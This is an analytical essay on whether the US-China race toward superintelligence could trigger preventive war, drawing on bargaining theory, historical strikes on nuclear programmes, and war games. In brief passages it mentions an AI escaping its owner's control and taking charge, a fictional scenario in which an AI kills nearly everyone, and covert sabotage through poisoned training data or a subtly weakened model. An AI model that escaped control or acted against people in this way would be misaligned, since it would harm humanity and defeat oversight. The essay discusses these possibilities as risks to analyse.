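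METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 13 models in the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This might be the start of an intelligence explosion, but much of the jump may be a one-off. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of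 training. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much faster AI as a whole is improving.

The acceleration is probably closer to twofold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

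METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share at less than half, reasoning that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments. The difference matters for the risk of war because, if progress depends on a growing supply of chips, a rival can see some of it coming and can try to obstruct that supply.

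Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow, though he thinks one is more likely than he used to and still "far from inevitable". A doubling of research speed rules out theories that a shortage of compute would already have stopped AI from accelerating research, but the shortage could still limit the acceleration later.

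A common model of an intelligence explosion shows why a short lead might suddenly become important. The model is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the ability of AI, t is time, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is greater than 1, ability approaches infinity as a fixed date nears.

Suppose two countries follow the same curve a month apart, with k set so that ability initially grows at a rate of 100% a year. If r is 1, the leader is always about 9% ahead. If r is 2, the leader also starts about 9% ahead, but its curve becomes vertical after 12 months. Two weeks before that, the leader's AI is three times as capable as its rival's, even though the lead is still one month.

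Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this vertical curve is harder to achieve than such models suggest. They leave out the "generation time", the time one AI system takes to produce a better one. If every generation takes four months, only three fit into a year, however large each improvement is. To get a vertical curve, the generations must keep getting shorter. If the first took six months and each one after that took half as long as the one before, an infinite number would fit into a year. Experiments and training runs can't shrink to nothing, so Ord expects the fastest growth to end when generations can't get any shorter. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, as when dA/dt = A log(A).

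This makes an overnight transformation less likely, though three very large improvements in a year would still frighten a rival. The largest training runs usually take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. At that pace, a country six months behind is only about two generations behind, whereas it would be six behind if a generation took one month. Ord himself warns that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind it.

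New weapons would take longer to produce than new software. An AI might design a better submarine detector in an afternoon, but a navy would still have to manufacture thousands of them, deploy them at sea and learn to use them. Mueller expects AGI to need more than a few years to spread widely through armed forces and economies. Robot factories could shorten this delay, although building the first ones would also take time. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they don't require manufacturing.

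These delays would give the rival time to protect itself, but also more time to attack, because a country with superintelligence is easier to stop before it has used it to strengthen its military. On the evidence so far, the shift in military power would more likely take years than weeks. In that time, the rival could plan an attack out of fear or, if it stayed calmer, perhaps find that it didn't need to attack.

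### What could end the unstable period?

Better-protected nuclear forces could end the danger without any agreement. If both countries had enough hidden weapons and backup command systems, neither would need to know exactly what the other's AI could do. This situation would be fairly stable once technology slowed down. Until then, a new sensor or cyberweapon might undo years of work, and some of the quickest fixes, such as launching on warning, make an accidental war more likely.

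Progress might also level off. Ord notes that explosive growth would probably run into some limit, and a country that was behind could then catch up. The result could resemble the later Cold War, with two well-armed rivals and few surprises. But there would be no clear signal that progress had reached its limit, and each government might suspect for years that the other had found a way past it.

Verified limits on AI could stop the race sooner. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could itself help to monitor arms control. Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement would hold around the time of superintelligence, because breakout, a sudden dash for the forbidden capability, would be too easy and too rewarding. The design of the limit affects how easy breakout would be. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a cap on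 pretraining and finds that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Anyone who broke the cap could then catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where AI would have been without it. If two governments adopted such a cap, the temptation to break it would grow over time unless they also restricted research into new methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap because it would provide more time.

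AI might also help governments make promises that they can't break. Two countries might jointly build a system that would shut down both countries' data centres if either cheated. Both would have to be certain that the system worked as intended and that the other side hadn't tampered with it, and nobody can yet give that assurance about an advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues add that governments could also use such commitments for coercion, by binding themselves to carry out a threat. The technology might also come too late, since an AI capable of enforcing such a treaty might be the one that the countries were ready to fight over.

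Lasting dominance by one country would end the rivalry most completely. It might be very stable, and that stability horrifies some people. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with an obedient robot army and police force would never again have to worry about a coup or an uprising. Rendall and colleagues point out that if the winner lost control of its AI, the AI could end up in charge instead. A government that expected either outcome would have its strongest reason to fight while it still could.

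## Why would a country attack rather than let its rival get there first?

A country might attack because it expected to become so weak that even a destructive war now looked better than the peace it would have to accept later. Superintelligence could create that expectation. But an open war between the United States and China would harm both countries so much that their leaders would probably choose it only if they were almost sure their own country faced a disastrous decline and also thought an attack would prevent it. Hacking and sabotage would do less harm, so leaders might try them even if they were less certain.

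### Why there is usually a deal to be had

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both of them better off. Fearon (1995) illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

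The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose country A would win a war, and with it the whole stake, with probability p, and that A and B would lose c_A and c_B by fighting, measured as shares of the stake. A would rather accept any share above p − c_A than fight, and B would rather let A have any share below p + c_B than fight. Both therefore prefer any settlement between those two points to war, a range c_A + c_B wide. The more destructive the war would be, the wider the range, so a nuclear war leaves the most room for agreement.

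Fearon asks why leaders ever fail to reach a deal that both sides would prefer to war. The lack of a world government to stop them from fighting isn't enough to explain it, and neither is the chance that the winner gains more than it loses, because both sides would still do better by settling.

One reason is that leaders prefer to hide some of what they know about their own strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff rated his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. AI could cause a similar problem: a government could prove that its AI can break into a rival's military networks by doing it, but the rival would then fix the vulnerabilities.

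Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after its leaders had become more certain about Hitler and concluded that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. Kreps hopes that governments will be calmer if they can follow each other's progress towards AGI, but a government might also attack because it understood its rival's progress well.

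### Why the rising country's promise is hard to believe

Fearon's other main reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Suppose A is about to become much stronger than B. To keep B from attacking now, A promises it generous terms for ever. But once A is stronger, it can demand new terms that B will have to accept, and nobody can hold A to its promise. B can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if each country knows exactly how strong the other is and neither is especially greedy.

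In Fearon's model, A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and rises to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. B attacks today if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a country values the next period compared with the present one. The left side is roughly the size of the shift in power. The right side shrinks quickly as δ approaches 1, because B pays for the war once but would suffer from its weakness for ever. In this model, patient governments are more willing than short-sighted ones to fight over a decline.

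Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the countries are fighting over. If both are very patient, B attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in A's chance of winning. The increase must exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10%, and about 43 points if it destroys 30%. If war destroys half, no increase is large enough, because A's chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. A large nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of what either government cares about.

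The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size, because Powell's condition applies to each round of bargaining separately. If war destroys 10% of the stake, a shift of 40 points in one round leads to war. The same shift spread over ten rounds doesn't have to, because A can offer B enough to prevent war each time, and B keeps most of its strength for the next round. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it could cause in one round a shift that would otherwise take many.

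A similar problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Israel might give up the Golan Heights for peace if it were sure that Syria would not use the high ground to demand more. Powell shows that countries can often trade such things in small pieces, but that bargaining can break down when one piece, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly change the military balance. Taiwan could be such a piece, because an American concession over the island might give China control of chip factories that the next generation of AI depends on.

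A country in decline may start a war even if it doesn't fear invasion. Fearon stresses that it attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", and he gives the example of Germany in 1914. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without invading Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and perhaps broken up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to do this, but nobody would have believed them.

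Fearon says, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Even if he is right, and the declining country would keep its independence, it might still lose much of its influence abroad. Whether its leaders would go to war to prevent that depends on which interests they consider vital, and Chinese leaders would probably include Taiwan.

A rising country can sometimes solve the commitment problem by giving away some of its new strength or making a binding promise, but such a promise is harder to make when the country's future advantage is enormous.

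### A simplified example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that today's stake is worth 1 and the future's is worth 20, because the future is long. The declining country would win a war today with probability 0.5 and a later war with probability q. Whoever wins today gets both stakes, so an attack is worth 0.5 × 21 = 10.5, minus the damage the country suffers in the war. If that damage is 3, the attack is worth 7.5.

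If the declining country waits, its rival can give it at most all of today's stake, worth 1. Later it will get a share of the future in proportion to its strength, worth 20q. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 + 20q, and the country attacks only if q falls below 0.325.

| Chance of winning later (q) | Waiting yields at most | Attacking yields, if war costs 3 | Attacking yields, if war costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
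| 0.5 | 11 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.325 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

If the harm from war is 12, as it might be for a nuclear war, the country never attacks, because even losing the entire future would be better than fighting for it.

Doubt about the shift makes an attack less attractive. Suppose q will fall to 0.1 if the rival's AI turns out to be as powerful as people fear, and will stay at 0.5 if it doesn't. If war costs 3, the declining country attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 44% likely, so it waits if it puts the chance at one in three.

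Doubt about whether the attack would work has the same effect. Instead of going to war, the country could strike its rival's AI programme. In this example, the strike also costs 3 and leaves the attacker with half of today's stake, but it may fail to stop the shift. The country attacks only if the chance that the shift is coming, multiplied by the chance that the strike would stop it, exceeds 44%. If both chances are 60%, the product is 36% and the country waits, but if both are 70%, the product is 49% and it attacks. A strike that only delayed the shift would be worth even less.

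The result for a war that costs 12 is less reassuring than it looks, because leaders would rarely be choosing a certain nuclear war. They might choose a limited strike that risks one. Suppose the strike costs 1 and is sure to work, the country is sure that q will otherwise fall to 0.1, and a nuclear war would cost a further 100. The strike is then worth 9.5 minus 100 times the risk of nuclear war, while waiting is worth 3, so the country will attack if it thinks the risk is below 6.5%. A government convinced that waiting would ruin it could rationally accept a substantial risk of nuclear war, though it would also need to be very confident in the other assumptions, such as that the strike would work.

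### How strong would the pressure be with AGI?

The most direct study of the question, Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concludes that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash suppose that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and examine three scenarios to ask what political consequences would follow. They find that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

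Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

AGI's enthusiasts expect it to cause a very large shift in power. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists four advantages that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: attacks that other states can't defend against, defences that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A leader who believed in all four might put q close to zero. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy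 (IAPS), collects arguments for and against a similar premise, that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

But Patell and Guest point out that a rival may not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other governments. If Chinese leaders thought each of these was 70% likely and independent of the others, they would put the chance of all three at only 34%. They might also expect to catch up later. These doubts are probably the best reason to think an attack is unlikely, but they could disappear quickly if American AI began to do things that Chinese leaders had thought impossible.

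Mueller mentions many possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them, but stopping a whole industry would be difficult. He thinks that crippling American AI with missiles or bombs would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties, so the most effective attacks would also be the most likely to bring severe retaliation. A covert cyberattack would be safer for the attacker but might delay its rival by only a few weeks.

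Mueller also worries that a government has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it will probably fail. The threat of similar damage in return would not necessarily deter a country that is losing the race, because it may be willing to sacrifice its own AI industry to ruin a better one.

Leaders who think that a war over Taiwan is coming anyway will treat its damage as unavoidable and compare fighting now with fighting later, when they would be weaker. Expecting a stronger rival to make excessive demands has a similar effect, because it also makes the later peace less attractive. In the simplified example, if the declining country expects losses of 3 from a future war as well, it attacks when q falls below 0.475 instead of 0.325, so a much smaller loss of power is enough to start a war.

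A country with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. Although it is ahead, its relative power will decline if its rival is about to catch up. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, while the other country would have to guess. It might have better weapons, such as AGI-assisted hacking, and so expect to lose less by attacking.

According to the revised study, the odds of an attack rise if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", and rise further if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for AI policy experts. Convincing governments that AI will transform the world may help them prepare, but it may also give them a reason to attack. Keeping quiet is risky too, because governments that discovered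 the technology's power late and suddenly might react with less thought.

Other writers think the risk is much higher. Patell and Guest place the *Superintelligence Strategy* of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme and the RAND study at the low one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem. The essay is about superintelligence, whereas Burdette and Demelash's definition of AGI includes AI that only matches people. Anyone who expects a much larger and faster shift in power will conclude that war is more likely, even with the same theory.

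The theory treats each country as a single rational decision-maker. IAPS considers this somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. Fearon also admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because an opponent stood firm in a crisis, though rational leaders should do this often. Real leaders may therefore miss deals that rational leaders would find, or avoid wars that rational leaders would choose.

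### What have governments done in the past?

Fear of decline has been a common motive for war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Other scholars think this motive rarely causes a war by itself, and power has often shifted without one, as when the United States overtook Britain. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and finds that the declining state's military strategy correctly predicts the outcome in a large majority of them. War was likely if the state planned to win by rapid manoeuvre and unlikely if it expected to have to wear its enemy down. This fits the bargaining theory, since a quick victory usually does the winner less harm. It also suggests that the danger from AI would increase if generals believed they could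 quickly cripple a rival's data centres.

The closest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build atomic bombs, and some officers and politicians wanted to attack before it had many. In 1950 the Truman administration publicly disowned its navy secretary, Francis Matthews, for suggesting a war to compel peace. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

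The serious drawbacks of an attack and doubts that it would work explain much of this restraint. An American military review in 1949 concluded that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked attack repugnant. And the monopoly ended sooner than the CIA expected. In July 1949 the agency thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government that planned to stop a rival's superintelligence at the last moment could easily misjudge how much time it had left.

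China's nuclear programme came closer to being a target. In 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union would take action against it or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 found that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and President Johnson's advisers decided against one a month before China's first test. In 1969, when China already had a few nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union considered striking its nuclear sites during a border conflict but held back.

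Governments have been much more willing to attack countries without nuclear weapons. Iran damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Israel destroyed it in 1981. The American-led coalition bombed other Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran responded with hundreds of missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel, a risk the Israeli government had been willing to take.

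These attacks often achieved less than the attackers hoped. Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. The strikes on Iran in 2025 did not end the dispute either, since Iran and the United States were in open conflict the following March.

In 2010 Kreps and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann published a statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but didn't carry out. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country that it had fought before, that was highly autocratic, or that had very different foreign policy interests from its own. They also concluded that states will accept serious consequences to stop a programme they consider a serious threat.

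All three conditions apply to how Washington sees Beijing, since the two countries fought each other in Korea. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Their findings are better evidence about why a government would want to attack than about whether it would attack a country that could destroy its cities.

A nuclear arsenal doesn't deter every attack. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries were already at war, so the case is weak evidence about attacks in peacetime, but it suggests that a limited strike on a nuclear power can stay limited.

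### How does a data centre differ from a reactor?

A data centre is easier to damage than a reactor, but destroying one would probably achieve less. Israel could set back Iraq's plutonium programme by hitting a single building because Iraq had no other reactor like it. An American or Chinese AI company can move work to another data centre, and copies of its models and algorithms can survive elsewhere. An attacker would have to hit many sites at once and then stop the rival from replacing the chips. If most of the computing power for the largest training runs were in a few places, an attack would be more effective, though the rival could still rebuild.

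Reactors and enrichment plants have fairly few uses, whereas one data centre might train a powerful model and also serve hospitals and banks. Bombing it would do more harm to civilians and might provoke a stronger response. It could also involve other countries. While fighting the United States in March 2026, Iran hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

A country also has more ways to covertly attack an AI project than a nuclear programme. Most of the methods have already been used against nuclear programmes. A computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and assassins have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. But AI depends much more on software than a bomb does. A hacker might corrupt training data or subtly weaken a model, and the victim might mistake the result for an ordinary failure. Mueller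 notes, however, that attacks small enough to hide may be too small to matter.

The timing of an attack on an AI programme would also differ from that of an attack on a nuclear one. Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor was running, partly because a later attack could have spread radioactive material. A data centre poses no such hazard, so an attacker can wait longer. But a nuclear programme has recognisable milestones, such as producing enough material for a bomb, from which an attacker can judge how much time is left. No agreed milestone marks the point at which an AI programme becomes too dangerous to allow or too advanced to stop. Without one, a government might cautiously wait for better evidence until an attack was useless, or attack out of fear when the programme was still years from superintelligence.

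## By what steps could the competition become a war?

The competition would most likely become a war through a crisis that neither government planned, such as a clash near Taiwan or a series of reprisals for sabotage. One government might also deliberately bomb the other's data centres, but its leaders would know they were risking war, which would give them a good reason not to. Several things would have to go wrong in turn for any of these events to lead to war, so most incidents would probably end without fighting. But a close race could produce many incidents and leave leaders little time to deal with each one.

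### Sabotage that comes to light

Suppose a large training run at an American AI company fails and intelligence agencies suspect China. Washington might retaliate in secret rather than accuse Beijing publicly, since it would not have to justify the attack and Beijing would be free not to respond. Chinese officials then find damage in one of their data centres. If China's leaders knew their side had sabotaged the training run, they will probably recognise the damage as retaliation. If the run failed because of an ordinary fault, or a Chinese agency sabotaged it without telling them, they will see an unprovoked attack and may retaliate.

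The exchange becomes much more dangerous once the public notices it. A power failure that stops a data centre might also cut power to a hospital, and a government whose citizens have died can't easily keep the exchange secret.

Spying can be mistaken for sabotage. An intruder who breaks into a company's network to copy a model may also be able to damage it, and the company may not know which the intruder intended. Both governments have strong reasons to spy on each other's AI projects, so both may often face this uncertainty.

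Doubt about who launched a cyberattack tends to slow a government's response. In cyber-crisis games described by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. Such delays give officials time to find out what happened, but they also help attackers who hide well. If a government thought a few weeks could decide the race to superintelligence, it might retaliate before it had proof.

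Cyberattacks have so far done less damage than many people expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes this mainly to a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to relieve. If he is right, past attacks are a weak guide to what two governments with thousands of automated hackers might do to each other.

Even small risks add up if covert operations are repeated. If each operation had a 1% chance of leading to open fighting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 would do so is about 40%. At 0.1% each, it is about 5%. Nobody knows the true figure, and it would not stay constant. Governments might learn to handle these operations, or they might lose patience.

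The best-known fictional version of this path is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and the president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has isolated its data centres from outside networks. Both countries move forces towards Taiwan, but they don't go to war in either of the story's two endings, although in one of them the AI kills nearly everyone.

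The story is set earlier than its writers' median forecasts for AGI, which ranged from 2028 to 2035. It is a useful illustration of how a theft could come to involve navies, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented the events, so it is not evidence of how likely such events are.

### An open strike on data centres

A country that openly attacked its rival's data centres would be counting on the war staying small. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as the superintelligence it wanted to prevent. But they think a rival might expect to avoid that retaliation with a limited attack that destroyed enough data centres and chip factories to end the American lead. They mention cyberattacks, conventional weapons and even tactical nuclear weapons as possible means. They also suggest that having a non-nuclear option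 makes an attack more likely, because the attacker expects a milder response.

A limited strike on data centres could escalate because the country attacked would decide how to respond, and would have to start deciding before it knew how large the attack was. To bomb data centres deep inside China, American aircraft would probably first have to destroy radars and air defences, which is also how a much larger war would begin. A long-range Chinese missile aimed at a data centre in Virginia would look much the same in flight whether or not it carried a nuclear warhead. Attacking a data centre's power supply might seem less violent, but it could also cut off cities and military bases on the same grid.

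The idea became a public controversy because CNAS had recommended in August 2026 that officials hold an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study and once worked on national security in the Obama administration, wants officials to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and physical attacks. Physical attacks could include strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reported that Stokes wanted the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. He proposed studying an attack, and he accepted that carrying one out could lead to a general war.

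William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the newspaper that striking data centres because of how China might use them later would be "the height of recklessness". Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that Beijing should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (Yam News), in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), he wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. Hu said he aimed to deter an attack.

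Hu's article shows how a strike that Americans considered limited might look from Beijing, but he is a commentator, so we can't infer from it what China's leaders would do. Armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, and the Pentagon has probably considered this one. But public discussion of such plans gives Chinese leaders a reason to expect an attack, and perhaps to prepare their own.

Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 show that a government at war may target an American company's data centres even when they are in other countries. The strikes are weak evidence about whether a government would strike first in peacetime, because the fighting had already begun and Iran was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

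The Gulf strikes suggest another form an open attack could take. If an American company trained its models partly abroad, a rival might attack the foreign site because that seemed less provocative than attacking American soil. The US government would then have to decide how much it was willing to risk over a site in another country, and the host government would have its own views on how to respond.

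### How would officials decide?

RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to find out how the competition could become a war through its "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who recommend a course of action to the president, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, which works out at about 13 players per run.

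RAND ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. It begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players must therefore judge two technical claims, one about a rival and one from a company that wants help, before deciding how to respond to either.

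*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

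Players often proposed undramatic steps, such as more investment, looser energy rules, and access for AI companies to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a claimed AGI was real and whether its advantage would last. Such an assessment could prevent a war if it exposed a false alarm, but it might make war more likely if it confirmed the claim.

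Nobody in the exercise plays China, so the players never find out how Beijing would respond to their advice. Six runs are too few to estimate how often anything would happen. Even if players chose a certain option in 39% of all possible runs, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody chose it in any of the six.

Role-play is better at revealing how people reason. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers have few other ways to study how one might begin, as an article on the national security site War on the Rocks points out. The article says much of a game's value lies in learning how and why players make their decisions, particularly when the game is run only once or twice. Players bring their professional habits to the game, but they know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and the designers have chosen the crisis in advance.

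### A crisis over Taiwan

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if nobody were trying to build superintelligence. China claims the island, and the United States supplies it with weapons. The AI race makes Taiwan more important to both countries because both want its chips and, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

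Suppose China responds to an American arms sale to Taiwan by stopping and searching ships on their way to the island. American leaders might normally be willing to spend months negotiating. But if they thought superintelligence was a year away, they would see every month without new chips as a month lost in the race, and they would be more tempted to send warships to break the blockade. Likewise, if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to pull far ahead, they could see a blockade as a way to slow it down without attacking American territory.

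Dependence on Taiwan's chips may also discourage a war. Taiwan's chip factories rely on imported machines and materials and on thousands of specialist engineers, so an invader would be unlikely to capture the factories in working order. A country that needed the chips would lose a great deal by fighting. This prospect deters China less than it once did, because American export controls already deny it many of the best AI chips. If a war stopped production, China would lose its supply of less advanced chips, but the United States might lose its lead in AI.

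Better military AI might not make a war over Taiwan safer for the side that had it. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment says in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating 2026) that if the United States used AI so much more effectively than China that it could quickly win such a war, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. A slower defeat would leave time to negotiate.

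War games about an invasion of Taiwan support part of Acton's argument, though they did not test the effect of AI. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a series in which China's invasion force faced defeat in twelve games, and the China team recommended using nuclear weapons in seven games. In two of those seven, the American team then withdrew and accepted a Chinese enclave on the island. The pressure to use nuclear weapons came from losing, so an invasion that failed faster would presumably create that pressure sooner.

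Nuclear use did not always lead to a general nuclear war in these games. Two China teams began by detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude, where its electromagnetic pulse disrupts electronics below. Only one of the two American teams replied in kind, and both games continued with conventional fighting until the invasion failed. It would be rash to rely on a real war staying limited in this way, because a president would not know whether the next explosion would be high above the sea or over Los Angeles.

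The fighting might also reach the American mainland early, through cyberattacks on the ports and railways that supply the armed forces. In the game behind *Red Kraken*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the American team spread its defences across traditional infrastructure and newer AI systems. The Chinese team concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, though trains and aircraft kept running. Most Americans could cope with that disruption, but it might matter more to a navy trying to send supplies across the Pacific in the first week of a war.

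### Machines that shorten the time to decide

The Hoover Institution's game about military AI is also set during a naval standoff near Taiwan. Players from government, the armed forces, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension rose between the United States and China, according to the archive record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*. Keating took part in a later session in Washington in autumn 2025, where a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played the generals who advise Xi Jinping.

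In the script, the United States announces a large sale of missiles to Taiwan, China responds with military exercises, and an American aircraft carrier arrives to hold its own exercises. A Chinese maritime militia fires on an American helicopter without hurting anyone. The commander of the Chinese naval force then asks permission to switch on an AI system that can coordinate the defences of all his ships and fire at threats faster than any human. The system has reached 95% accuracy in tests but has never been used in combat.

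Keating's group switched the system on but required a human to give the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of the people on board. American ships began joint patrols with the Taiwanese navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

The accident was scripted, so the game can't show how often such a system would fail. It is better evidence of what the players were willing to do. All the groups insisted on human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. Real Chinese generals might choose differently from Americans playing them, especially if they thought they would lose their ships while waiting for approval.

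If the system judges each close encounter with 95% accuracy, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 encounters. If an officer checks its recommendations and catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%. Not every mistake would start a fight, but the officer would probably catch fewer of them if he had only a few seconds to check each recommendation.

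Automated systems on both sides could escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs responding to one another helped cut the Dow Jones index by almost 9% within minutes. The market recovered most of that loss in less than an hour. Military losses would be permanent, and a "flash war" might leave both governments with casualties to avenge before either had decided to fight.

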